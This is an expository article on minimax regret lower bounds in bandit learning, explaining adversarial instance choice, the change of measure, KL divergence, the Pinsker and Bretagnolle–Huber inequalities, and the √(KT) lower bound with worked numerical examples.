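# Minimax lower bounds for sequential learning: adversarially chosen rewards and change of measure

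## What does a lower bound on regret say, and why does its proof use an adversary?

Sequential learning is the study of algorithms that choose actions one after another and see only the consequences of the actions they chose. For example, a news site picks a headline for each visitor and learns whether that visitor clicked, but not whether a different headline would have done better. A lower bound in this field is a theorem that, for every algorithm, there is a problem on which it loses at least a stated amount of reward. A minimax lower bound concerns the worst problem in a given class. Its proof usually uses an adversary, an imaginary opponent who knows the algorithm and sets the rewards to make it perform badly.

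### The bandit protocol and regret

The simplest setting is the K-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The learner has K actions, called arms, and plays for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but doesn't see the rewards of the other arms. In the basic version, the stochastic bandit, each arm a has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ(a), and each pull of the arm draws a fresh reward from that distribution. The learner doesn't know the distributions or their means.

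"Learner" and "algorithm" both mean a rule, possibly randomised, that uses the history of arms and rewards to make the next choice. The theorems cover every such rule, however much computation it needs, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet and algorithms too slow to run.

Regret measures what the learner lost by not knowing the means. If μ_max is the largest mean and a(t) is the arm the learner pulls in round t, then

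expected regret = T · μ_max − E[μ(a(1)) + … + μ(a(T))].

The gap of arm a is μ_max − μ(a). Each pull of arm a adds this gap to the expected regret, so the expected regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of pulls. With two arms of mean 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that pulls the worse one 300 times has a regret of 30. The average loss per round stays constant if regret is proportional to T, and shrinks like 1/√T if regret is proportional to √T.

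### The order of the quantifiers

An instance is one environment together with one reward function. Write R(A, ν) for the expected regret of algorithm A on instance ν over T rounds. The minimax regret of a class of instances is

inf over A of [ sup over ν of R(A, ν) ],

the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. The expression works from left to right. The designer commits to A, and then the adversary, who can read A, looks for the ν that hurts it most. To prove that the minimax regret is at least L, one must show that for every algorithm there exists an instance on which its regret is at least L (strictly, at least L or arbitrarily close to it).

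Swapping the two operations would make the statement trivial, because for any single known instance some algorithm has zero regret. If arm 3 is the best, for example, always pulling arm 3 achieves this, even though it is a poor algorithm in general. The theorem therefore has to let the bad instance depend on the algorithm.

The instance may also depend on the horizon T. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret can grow as slowly as log T, which seems to conflict with a minimax regret of order √T. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) explains the difference by the order of the quantifiers. Lai and Robbins fix the reward distributions and then let T grow, whereas a minimax bound fixes T and then takes the worst distributions for that T. With two arms, good algorithms have regret of order (log T)/gap, which is logarithmic in T if the gap is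 fixed at, say, 0.1. But an adversary who knows T can set the gap to 1/√T, and the same expression becomes √T · log T.

### What the adversary controls, and when

The environment consists of the fixed facts about which actions exist and how they lead to states and observations. The reward function gives each action its reward or reward distribution. In a K-armed bandit, the environment specifies only that there are K arms and that the learner can pull any of them at any time. The environment contains more in the motivating example of Auer and colleagues, where a sender repeatedly chooses a route for packets through a communication network. The available routes belong to the environment, and the reward for each route is the negative of its transmission cost.

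In proofs that follow this pattern, the adversary controls only the reward function. This restriction makes the theorem stronger, because the bound holds even for a learner that knows everything about the environment except the rewards in advance. The bound also holds for any larger class of problems, since adding instances cannot lower the worst-case regret. The restriction also simplifies the calculation. When two instances differ only in their rewards, the probabilities they assign to a full history of play share every factor except those that come from rewards, and the shared factors cancel in the ratio.

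The adversary can act at three different moments:

- Before play, once. The adversary picks one reward function, and the rewards in all T rounds come independently from its distributions. This is the stochastic bandit with a worst-case choice of means.
- Anew for each round. No fixed distribution need lie behind the rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round. An owner who writes down all the payoffs before the gambler walks in is an oblivious adversary. One who watches the gambler and reacts is an adaptive adversary.
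- After learning has ended. The learner explores without any rewards, and only then does the adversary announce the reward function for which the learner must produce a good policy. This problem, reward-free exploration, is interesting only where the environment itself takes effort to learn.

### Why a random choice of rewards is enough

Finding the worst instance for an arbitrary algorithm sounds hopeless, since the proof has to cover algorithms about which it knows nothing. The way round this is to let the adversary choose blindly. Take any probability distribution D over instances. For every algorithm A,

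sup over ν of R(A, ν) ≥ average of R(A, ν) when ν is drawn from D,

because a maximum is at least an average. If an algorithm has regret 3 on one instance and 17 on another, its average is 10, and at least one of the two values must be 10 or more. It is therefore enough to exhibit a single distribution D under which every algorithm has average regret at least L. The adversary no longer needs to read the algorithm at all.

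*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds* (Dekel and Menon, 2014) simplifies the proof further by treating the learner as a fixed function from histories to arms. This is enough because a randomised algorithm is a probability mixture of deterministic ones, so its average regret under D is no smaller than that of the best deterministic algorithm in the mixture. The paper also notes that finding a bad sequence of losses for a given algorithm is computationally difficult. Averaging over D avoids that search because it proves that a bad sequence exists without identifying it.

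A lower bound on worst-case regret implies only a weaker bound on average regret. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that if an algorithm has regret H on one of N instances, its average regret over them is only guaranteed to be at least H/N, which is too small to be useful when N is large. Proofs that use a large family of instances therefore show that regret is high on a constant fraction of them.

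Some proofs analyse how the algorithm behaves on a base instance, find an arm that it seldom pulls there, and raise that arm's mean. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, single out this dependence on the algorithm as the most notable difference between recent lower bounds for interactive problems and those of classical statistics, where the data don't depend on what the statistician does. An interactive learner chooses which data to collect, which makes the amount of information it gathers harder to bound.

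A lower bound for random rewards also holds, by an averaging argument, against an adversary who sets rewards round by round. All K × T rewards can be drawn from their distributions before play and written in a table, and an oblivious adversary could have chosen any such table. Against an adversary, the learner is compared with the arm that has the highest total in the table, and on average that total is at least the expected total of the arm with the highest mean. For example, if two fair coins are each flipped 100 times, each has an expected count of 50 heads, but the larger of the two counts averages about 52.8. In the terms of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the best arm in expectation, never exceeds the expected regret, which compares it with the best arm in hindsight. So if the pseudo-regret under random rewards is at least L, the average regret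 over tables is also at least L, and the learner's regret on some table must be at least L. An adaptive adversary can ignore what it sees and play that table, so the bound holds against adaptive adversaries as well.

### The recipe, with two coins

Most minimax lower bounds in this field come from the same four steps.

1. Build a hard family: a set of instances whose rewards differ only slightly and for which no single action is good throughout.
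2. Show that the data barely distinguish the members, so that any one algorithm produces nearly the same distribution of histories on each. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio between two distributions.
3. Show that failing to distinguish costs reward. An algorithm that behaves alike on two instances with different best arms must often pull a bad arm on at least one of them.
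4. Tune the gap. A small gap hides the best arm but makes mistakes cheap, and a large one makes mistakes expensive but easy to avoid.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.50 or 0.51. After 625 flips, the expected number of heads is 312.5 in one case and 318.75 in the other, a difference of only half the standard deviation, which is 12.5. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that when the two probabilities are 1/2 and (1 + ε)/2, any decision rule needs more than 1/(4ε²) flips to be right with probability 0.99 in both cases. Here ε is 0.02, so the bound is 625 flips. The true requirement is much higher, about 54,000 flips by a normal approximation. Lower-bound proofs often lose constant factors like this, but the bound scales correctly with ε, since halving ε quadruples the number of flips needed.

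The same coins can form a two-armed bandit, with one coin of each kind as the arms, a reward of 1 for heads, and T = 10,000. The hard family has two instances, "left coin better" and "right coin better", and a fair toss decides between them. The learner knows everything except the result of that toss. The two coins are practically equally informative, so the learner has no reason to explore, and its best strategy is to pull whichever coin is more likely to be the better one given the flips so far. By the same normal approximation, it still pulls the wrong coin in about 26% of the rounds. Each wrong pull adds 0.01 to the expected regret, for a total of about 26. No learner has a lower average over the two instances, so by the averaging step every learner has a regret of about 26 or more on at least one of them.

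Repeating the calculation with other gaps shows what the tuning step is for.

| Gap between the coins | Share of rounds spent on the worse coin | Expected regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | about 5 |
| 0.01 | 26% | about 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | about 5 |

With the tiny gap, the learner does little better than guessing, but its mistakes add little regret. It finds the good coin within a few hundred flips when the gap is large. Regret is largest when the gap is near 1/√T, which is 0.01 here. The learner then picks the worse coin in a constant fraction of the T rounds and loses about 1/√T each time, so the regret is proportional to √T.

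With two arms, little of this loss comes from the restriction that the learner sees only the coin it pulls. Dekel and Menon prove the same √T rate for a learner that sees the losses of both options in every round, using noisy losses with a gap of 1/√T. The restriction matters more as the number of arms K grows. When all rewards are visible, the minimax regret is of order √(T log K), whereas a learner that sees only its own reward must suffer regret of order √(KT).

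### Where the method came from, and what a matching upper bound adds

The ideas behind the adversarial lower bound are older than the bound itself. Abraham Wald brought the minimax criterion into statistics in the 1940s and, as Chen and colleagues recount, connected it to von Neumann's theory of games. Lucien Le Cam's two-point method, from 1973, reduced proving lower bounds for estimation to telling two hypotheses apart. Bandit problems go back to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, and Robbins gave them their modern form in 1952. Lai and Robbins proved their logarithmic lower bound in 1985, and Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved a finite-sample minimax version in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem*. Game theorists had meanwhile worked on repeated play against an opponent. In 1968 Baños studied a player who sees only its own payoffs, which is the adversarial bandit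 problem, though nobody recognised it as a bandit problem for quite some time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) combined the two lines of work in *Gambling in a rigged casino*. They let an adversary set the rewards and proved the √(KT) lower bound by drawing those rewards at random.

In 1995 nobody knew whether that lower bound gave the true growth rate of minimax regret. The best guarantee Auer and colleagues had for an algorithm grew like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring K and constant factors, that is 10,000, while the lower bound is 1,000. Either a better algorithm or a harder family of problems was still to be found, and they listed the question as open. Settling such a question takes both a lower bound and an algorithm with a matching guarantee, because either bound alone may be loose (zero, for example, is a valid lower bound on minimax regret).

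A better algorithm eventually matched the lower bound up to a constant factor. In 2002 the same four researchers showed that Exp3, which gives each arm a weight exponential in its estimated total reward, has a regret of at most 2.63 · √(KT ln K) against any oblivious adversary. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(ln K), which Audibert and Bubeck removed in 2009 for oblivious adversaries. The matching bounds fix the growth rate of the minimax regret, so no algorithm can improve the worst-case rate. They also confirm that the hard family captures what makes the problem difficult.

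Even so, the constants in the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. Auer and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2002 of one twentieth of √(KT) or T, whichever is smaller. For K = 10 arms and T = 100,000 rounds, this makes the regret at least 50 on some instance, while Exp3 is guaranteed a regret of at most about 4,000.

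## How does a small divergence force every algorithm to err?

A lower-bound proof measures how much the data from two instances differ and uses this to bound how much any algorithm's behaviour can change between them.

Fix an algorithm and a horizon T. Let P(h) be the probability of a history h of arms and rewards under the first instance and Q(h) its probability under the second. The formulas below use sums over histories, which become integrals of densities when rewards are continuous.

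### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h) is the factor by which the second instance makes the history h more probable than the first does. An event E is a set of histories, for example all those in which the algorithm pulls arm 3 fewer than 100 times. If P(h) is positive wherever Q(h) is, then multiplying and dividing by P(h) gives

Q(E) = sum over h in E of Q(h) = sum over h in E of P(h) · Q(h)/P(h) = E_P[1_E · Q/P],

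where E_P is the expectation under the first instance and 1_E equals 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. This identity is the change of measure. It expresses what the algorithm does on one instance as a weighted average of what it does on another.

For example, take 100 flips of a coin that is fair under P and lands heads with probability 0.6 under Q. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. A sequence with 50 heads has a ratio of 0.13, and one with 60 heads has a ratio of 7.5. The average ratio under P is 1 for this and any other pair of coins, as the identity shows when E contains all histories. This average is therefore useless as a measure of the difference between P and Q, but the average of the ratio's logarithm is a good one.

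### KL divergence and total variation

In the KL divergence, the mean log-likelihood ratio, the first distribution stands on top and also does the averaging:

KL(P, Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)] = sum over h of P(h) · ln(P(h)/Q(h)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Two kinds of reward appear in most proofs:

- Gaussian rewards with means μ and μ′ and the same variance σ² have divergence (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²).
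- Bernoulli rewards, which equal 1 with probability p or q and 0 otherwise, have divergence kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence between Bernoulli rewards with means 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.0204 in one direction and 0.0201 in the other, so it isn't symmetric. For Gaussian rewards with the same means and a fair coin's variance of 1/4, it is 0.02. In each case the divergence is about twice the square of the gap between the means, so halving the gap quadruples the number of flips needed to tell two coins apart.

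Total variation, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference P(E) − Q(E) over all events E. It also equals 1 minus the sum over h of min(P(h), Q(h)), the probability that the two distributions share. For Bernoulli rewards it is |p − q|. For Gaussian rewards it is 2Φ(|μ − μ′|/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the pairs with means 0.5 and 0.6, total variation is 0.10 in the Bernoulli case and 0.08 in the Gaussian case.

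Proofs need both total variation and KL divergence. Total variation directly limits how much an algorithm's behaviour can change, but it is hard to compute for long histories. KL divergence is easy to compute because it adds up over independent observations. For example, suppose a coin with probability of heads 0.50 or 0.51 is flipped 625 times. The total variation is 0.01 per flip, and adding these values gives 6.25, even though total variation can't exceed 1. The total variation for the whole sequence is about 0.20. The KL divergence is 0.0002 per flip, and the divergence for the whole sequence is exactly 625 times that, or 0.125.

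### Le Cam's two-point bound

Suppose that the event A is a mistake under the first instance and that its complement, "not A", is a mistake under the second. Then

P(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

This is Le Cam's two-point bound. It holds with equality if A contains exactly the histories that are more probable under Q. The best decision rule therefore compares the two likelihoods, and even that rule has a total error of 1 − TV.

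To turn errors into regret, consider two arms whose means differ by a gap Δ. The left arm is better under P and the right arm under Q. Let A be the event that the learner pulls the left arm in at most half the rounds. Under P, the learner then loses at least ΔT/2. If A doesn't happen, it loses at least ΔT/2 under Q. The two expected regrets therefore add up to at least (ΔT/2) · (1 − TV), and the larger of them is at least

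(ΔT/4) · (1 − TV(P, Q)).

### From KL divergence to total variation

Two inequalities connect the divergence that a proof can compute with the total variation it needs. Pinsker's inequality states that

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2).

The constant in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) shows that the ratio of KL to TV² approaches 2 for a fair coin and a coin whose bias shrinks to zero. But total variation never exceeds 1, and the inequality's upper bound reaches 1 when the divergence is 2, so it gives no information at or above that point.

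Bretagnolle and Huber published an inequality in 1978 that still works for large divergences. For every event A,

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P, Q)).

The proof has three steps.

1. Each history belongs either to A or to its complement, and so contributes either P(h) or Q(h) to the left-hand side. The left-hand side is therefore at least m, the sum over h of min(P(h), Q(h)).
2. The product P(h)Q(h) equals the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of √(P(h)Q(h)) is at most m times the sum of max(P(h), Q(h)). The second factor is 2 − m, since the smaller and larger probabilities together add up to 2. It is therefore at most 2, and m is at least half the squared sum.
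3. The sum of √(P(h)Q(h)) equals E_P[√(Q/P)]. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of this mean is at least the mean logarithm, which is E_P[½ ln(Q/P)] = −½ KL(P, Q). Squaring the sum gives at least exp(−KL(P, Q)).

Keeping the factor 2 − m in the second step, instead of rounding it up to 2, gives a slightly stronger result. Since m = 1 − TV, the product m(2 − m) is 1 − TV², and therefore

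TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P, Q))).

Canonne finds that this form is never worse than Pinsker's inequality by more than a factor of √2. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derives the smallest upper bound on total variation that depends only on the KL divergence. This bound has no simple closed form, but a one-dimensional minimisation gives the values in the last column.

| KL divergence | Pinsker's bound on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV | Best possible bound on TV |
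|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.00 (empty) | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.58 (empty) | 0.997 | 0.993 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a stronger bound than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality when the divergence is below about 1.6, and a weaker one above that. It is nearly tight for small divergences. The choice between them matters most when an algorithm must be almost certain of its answer. For example, suppose a test must decide whether the earlier coin's probability of heads is 0.50 or 0.51, and may err with probability at most 0.01 in either case. The total variation between the two distributions of flips must then be at least 0.98. By Pinsker's inequality, this takes at least about 9,600 flips, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality raises the minimum to about 16,100. Both improve on the simpler textbook bound of 625 flips, though the normal approximation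 puts the true requirement at about 54,000.

When the permitted error falls to one in a million, the true requirement rises to about 226,000 flips and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound to about 62,000. Pinsker's bound stays just under 10,000, however small the permitted error becomes. In Canonne's general version of this example, the number of flips must grow in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the bias and δ the permitted error, but Pinsker's inequality recovers only the 1/ε² factor.

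### The divergence of a whole history

The flips in these examples are independent, and their number is fixed. A bandit learner chooses each arm based on earlier rewards, so its observations aren't independent. The KL divergence between the distributions of its histories still has a simple formula.

Let P_a and Q_a be the reward distributions of arm a under the two instances, and let π(a | past) be the probability that the learner picks arm a after a given past. A history with arms a(1), a(2), … and rewards x(1), x(2), … has probability

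P(h) = π(a(1)) · P_a(1)(x(1)) · π(a(2) | a(1), x(1)) · P_a(2)(x(2)) · …

Under the second instance, the reward factors change from P_a to Q_a, but the factors π stay the same. The learner doesn't know which instance it faces, so after the same past it must choose with the same probabilities. All the factors π therefore cancel in the ratio, leaving

ln(P(h)/Q(h)) = sum over rounds t of ln(P_a(t)(x(t))/Q_a(t)(x(t))).

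This cancellation lets the proof cover every algorithm, because it assumes nothing about π.

It remains to average under P. Given the past and the choice of arm a in round t, the reward has distribution P_a, so the expected value of that round's term is KL(P_a, Q_a). Each pull of arm a contributes this amount. With N_a for the number of times the learner pulls arm a, the total is

KL(P, Q) = sum over arms a of E_P[N_a] · KL(P_a, Q_a).

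This is the divergence decomposition. Auer and colleagues used its Bernoulli case in their proof of the adversarial lower bound. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves it for general rewards with the chain rule, by which each new observation adds its expected divergence given the past. The proof represents the learner's randomness by a fresh uniform random number in each round, which adds no divergence because it has the same distribution under both instances.

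KL(P, Q) is an expectation under P, so the pull counts in the formula come from the first instance alone. An adversary can therefore compute the divergence without knowing how often the learner pulls an arm after its rewards change. Suppose that in a base instance every arm's reward is a fair coin flip, and the learner pulls arm 7 only 100 times on average in 10,000 rounds. The adversary raises the mean of arm 7 to 0.6. The other arms don't change and contribute zero, so the divergence is 100 × 0.0204, or about 2.04.

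The reverse divergence, KL(Q, P), uses the pull counts under the altered instance. If the learner finds the better arm in that instance and pulls it 8,000 times, the reverse divergence is about 161, and the resulting lower bound is too small to be useful. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality holds for either order, so a proof can use whichever divergence is smaller. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) states the inequality with both orders and keeps the larger of the two lower bounds.

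The decomposition also completes the two-coin example, with arms of mean 0.50 and 0.51 in an unknown order. Swapping the coins changes both arms by the same amount, so each of the 10,000 rounds adds 0.0002 to the divergence whichever arm the learner pulls, for a total of 2. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, and the sharper Bretagnolle–Huber bound gives a regret of at least 25 × 0.07, or 1.75. With a gap of 0.005, the divergence falls to 0.5, and Pinsker's inequality gives a larger lower bound of 12.5 × 0.5, or 6.25.

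The same calculation works for any horizon. With a gap of Δ, the divergence is about 2Δ²T, so by Pinsker's inequality the regret is at least (ΔT/4) · (1 − Δ√T). This bound is largest when Δ = 1/(2√T), where it equals √T/16. The √T growth rate is right, but the constant is about a quarter of what the direct calculation gave for these coins. The constant is smaller partly because the argument counts regret only when the learner is wrong in at least half the rounds, and partly because it uses Pinsker's upper bound of 0.50 instead of the actual total variation, about 0.38.

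The forced error can also be a pull count far from its mean. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the same steps to show that an algorithm's pull counts must vary from run to run. The proof compares two instances with Gaussian rewards whose gaps between the best arm and the inferior arms differ so slightly that the divergence is at most 1/2. Suppose the learner pulls inferior arms 1,000 times on average in the first instance and 3,000 times in the second, and let A be the event that this count exceeds 2,000. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probability of A in the first instance and the probability of its complement in the second add up to at least 0.30, so one of them is at least 0.15. In that instance the count is at least 1,000 away from its mean with probability at least 0.15, so its standard deviation is at least about 390.

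### Learners that choose when to stop

Some algorithms decide for themselves when they have enough data. A stopping time is a rule for ending the experiment that uses only what the algorithm has observed so far. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, extend the change of measure to such rules. They assume that the algorithm stops eventually with probability 1 and that, for every arm, the two reward distributions rule out the same outcomes. Then for every event E that the data settle by the time the algorithm stops,

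sum over arms a of E_P[N_a] · KL(P_a, Q_a) ≥ kl(P(E), Q(E)),

where N_a now counts pulls up to the stopping time and kl is the Bernoulli divergence defined above.

Their proof works directly with L = ln(P/Q), the log-likelihood ratio of all the data at the moment of stopping. The change-of-measure identity still holds there and reads Q(E) = E_P[1_E · exp(−L)]. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) lists this identity among its basic tools. Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

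Q(E) = P(E) · E_P[exp(−L) | E] ≥ P(E) · exp(−E_P[L | E]).

Taking logarithms shows that the mean of L on the event E is at least ln(P(E)/Q(E)). The same argument gives a bound on the complement of E. Weighting the two bounds by P(E) and 1 − P(E) and adding them gives E_P[L] ≥ kl(P(E), Q(E)). Kaufmann and colleagues compute E_P[L] with Wald's identity. It states that the expected sum of a random number of independent terms equals the expected number of terms times their mean, provided the decision to stop does not depend on future terms. Each arm therefore contributes its expected number of pulls times its divergence, as with a fixed horizon.

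The inequality is nearly tight for the coin whose probability of heads is 0.50 or 0.51. Let E be the event that a test declares the coin fair. If the test errs with probability at most 0.01 in either case, P(E) is at least 0.99 and Q(E) is at most 0.01, so the right-hand side is at least kl(0.99, 0.01), or about 4.50. Each flip adds 0.0002 to the divergence, so the test needs at least 22,500 flips on average. Wald's sequential test from 1945, which stops as soon as the likelihood ratio leaves a fixed interval, needs almost exactly that many.

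A test that fixes its number of flips in advance needs about 54,000. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two kinds of test more generally, for two Gaussian arms whose means are known but not which arm has which. As the permitted error δ shrinks, the sequential test needs about 2σ²/Δ² · ln(1/δ) samples on average, and the best fixed-length test needs four times as many. KL divergence doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the expected number of observations. A lower bound based only on KL divergence must therefore also hold for the sequential test, so it can't exceed 22,500 flips.

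### The same bound by data processing

Garivier and colleagues obtain the inequality without writing down a likelihood ratio. They use the data-processing inequality, by which no transformation of the data can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. One such transformation reduces the whole history to whether an event E occurred. The result is Bernoulli with parameter P(E) under P and Q(E) under Q, so KL(P, Q) ≥ kl(P(E), Q(E)).

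Pinsker's inequality now follows. As a function of p, the divergence kl(p, q) has value and slope zero at p = q, and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4. Integrating twice gives kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Hence |P(E) − Q(E)| is at most √(KL(P, Q)/2) for every event E, and the total variation, which is the largest such difference, satisfies the same bound.

Garivier and colleagues also replace the event by any quantity Z between 0 and 1 that the learner can compute from its history. To prove this version, they add to the history a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. It has the same distribution under both instances, so the divergence doesn't change. The event U ≤ Z has probability E_P[Z] under the first instance and E_Q[Z] under the second. Applying the yes-or-no version to that event gives

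sum over arms a of E_P[N_a] · KL(P_a, Q_a) ≥ kl(E_P[Z], E_Q[Z]).

Choosing Z = N_a/T, the share of rounds in which the learner pulls arm a, avoids the need for a threshold such as "at most half the rounds". In the example with arm 7, this share averages 0.01 under the base instance, or 100 of the 10,000 rounds, and the left-hand side is 2.04. The inequality kl(0.01, z) ≤ 2.04 holds only for z up to about 0.88. When arm 7 is the best arm, the learner therefore pulls other arms in at least 12% of the rounds on average. Each of these rounds adds 0.1 to the regret, so the total is at least 120.

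Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, apply the same reduction to many pairs of distributions. They choose an event for each pair, average the events' probabilities separately under the first and second distributions, and show that the Bernoulli divergence between the two averages is at most the average KL divergence of the pairs. Fano's inequality, which handles many competing hypotheses, then requires only a lower bound on the Bernoulli divergence.

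They also compare this implicit change of measure with the older, explicit kind. Their example is the probability that the average of n coin flips exceeds a value x larger than the coin's true mean. The classical proof uses an explicit likelihood ratio between this coin and one with a mean slightly above x, and applies the law of large numbers to show that the average log ratio is close to its expectation. The new proof uses only the expectation. But with an explicit ratio, a prover can discard the histories on which the ratio behaves badly.

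### Infinite divergence and rare events

KL(P, Q) is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but probability zero under Q. Suppose an arm's reward is always 0 under one instance, while under the other it is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Over 10 pulls, the total variation is only about 0.10. If the instance with occasional rewards comes first, the divergence is infinite, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the total error. If the other instance comes first, the divergence is about 0.10. Swapping the order therefore solves the problem here, provided that the prover can control the pull counts under the instance that now comes first.

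Sometimes neither order of the divergence gives a useful bound. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 0.99 under both instances, and otherwise gives 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A single reward other than 1/2 identifies the instance, so both divergences are infinite. Yet with probability 0.605, the first 50 pulls all give 1/2, so the learner has gained no information about the instance.

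A finite divergence can also be large when two distributions are hard to tell apart. Suppose that an outcome has probability 0.01 under P and exp(−1000) under Q, and that all other outcomes have the same relative probabilities under both. The rare outcome contributes about 10 to the divergence, so the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees a total error of only about 0.00002. But the total variation distance is 0.01, so every decision rule has a total error of at least 0.99.

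Truncation repairs the argument by leaving out the troublesome histories. Choose a set G of histories that is very probable under P and on which ln(P/Q) is at most some constant c. For every event E, the change of measure gives

Q(E) ≥ Q(E and G) = E_P[1_(E and G) · Q/P] ≥ exp(−c) · P(E and G) ≥ exp(−c) · (P(E) − P(not G)).

In the example with the outcome of probability exp(−1000), G excludes only that outcome. The constant c can then be 0, so Q(E) is at least P(E) − 0.01. In the example with 50 pulls, G contains the histories in which every reward is 1/2. The two instances agree exactly on G, so the total error of any decision rule is at least the probability of G, 0.605, which is the true minimum.

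One can also truncate first and then use KL divergence. Conditioning P on G gives a probability distribution, but restricting Q to G leaves a total probability below 1, so the standard inequalities don't directly apply. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026), a paper on parallel sampling, handles this by adding an artificial outcome, a "cemetery", that has the missing probability under Q and probability zero under P. The usual proofs, including that of Pinsker's inequality, then work without rescaling Q.

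The other repair replaces KL divergence with the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H²(P, Q) = sum over h of (√P(h) − √Q(h))² = 2 − 2 · (sum over h of √(P(h)Q(h))).

H² never exceeds 2. Gerchinovitz and colleagues place H² and the KL divergence in one family, the f-divergences, whose members differ in how heavily they weight outcomes that Q rules out. If P gives such outcomes any probability, the KL divergence is infinite, but H² increases only by that probability. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists the inequality TV ≤ H · √(1 − H²/4), which follows from the first two steps of the Bretagnolle–Huber proof. The KL divergence enters only in the third step, so the first two don't require it to be finite.

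For independent samples, the sum of √(P(h)Q(h)) is the product of the sums for each sample. In the example with 50 pulls, it is 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, so the total variation is at most 0.80. The true total variation is 0.395, so truncation is more accurate here, but the Hellinger bound requires no choice of G. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives a simpler version, in which the total variation between two samples of size n is at most √n times the Hellinger distance between single observations.

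When a learner chooses its own observations, the sum in the Hellinger distance no longer factors by arm, because later choices depend on earlier rewards. If every arm's own sum is at least ρ, the sum for the whole history is still at least ρ to the power T, but this bound treats all T rounds as if the learner had pulled the most informative arm each time. If only arm 7 differs between the instances, and the learner pulls it 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the KL decomposition counts only those 100 pulls, while the Hellinger bound counts all 10,000 rounds. Bandit proofs therefore usually keep the KL divergence and let the adversary choose rewards for which it is finite and small, such as Gaussian rewards or nearly fair coins.

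## How much regret must any algorithm suffer with K arms?

With two arms, the change of measure gives a regret lower bound of order √T. More arms make the problem harder because the learner has to spread its T rounds over all of them. An even split gives each arm T/K pulls, enough to estimate a mean to within about √(K/T) when rewards have variance 1. The learner can't reliably detect an advantage of that size, and failing to play the better arm in most rounds adds about T · √(K/T) = √(KT) to the regret. A proof has to show that no other division of the rounds avoids this loss.

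### Raising the least-pulled arm

The shortest proof uses Gaussian rewards of variance 1. Liu's *Hardness of Bandits* gives this proof with explicit constants for any T ≥ K − 1. The proof starts with a fixed algorithm and a fixed gap Δ.

1. In the first instance, P, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0.
2. The adversary works out how often the algorithm pulls each arm on average under P. The K − 1 inferior arms share at most T pulls, so one of them, arm i, gets at most T/(K − 1).
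3. In the second instance, Q, the adversary raises the mean of arm i from 0 to 2Δ and changes nothing else. Arm i is now the best, arm 1 falls short of it by Δ, and the remaining arms fall short by 2Δ.
4. Only arm i differs between the instances, so the divergence decomposition has a single term: KL(P, Q) = E_P[N_i] · (2Δ)²/2 ≤ 2Δ²T/(K − 1).
5. Let A be the event that the learner pulls arm 1 in at most half the rounds. It costs at least ΔT/2 under P, and its complement costs at least ΔT/2 under Q. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two regrets add up to at least (ΔT/4) · exp(−KL(P, Q)), so the larger one is at least (ΔT/8) · exp(−2Δ²T/(K − 1)).
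6. The choice Δ = √((K − 1)/(4T)) maximises this expression. The divergence is then at most ½, and the regret is at least √((K − 1)T)/(16√e).

Arm i's new mean must exceed Δ. If it only equaled Δ, arm i would tie with arm 1, and a learner that always pulled arm 1 would have no regret on either instance.

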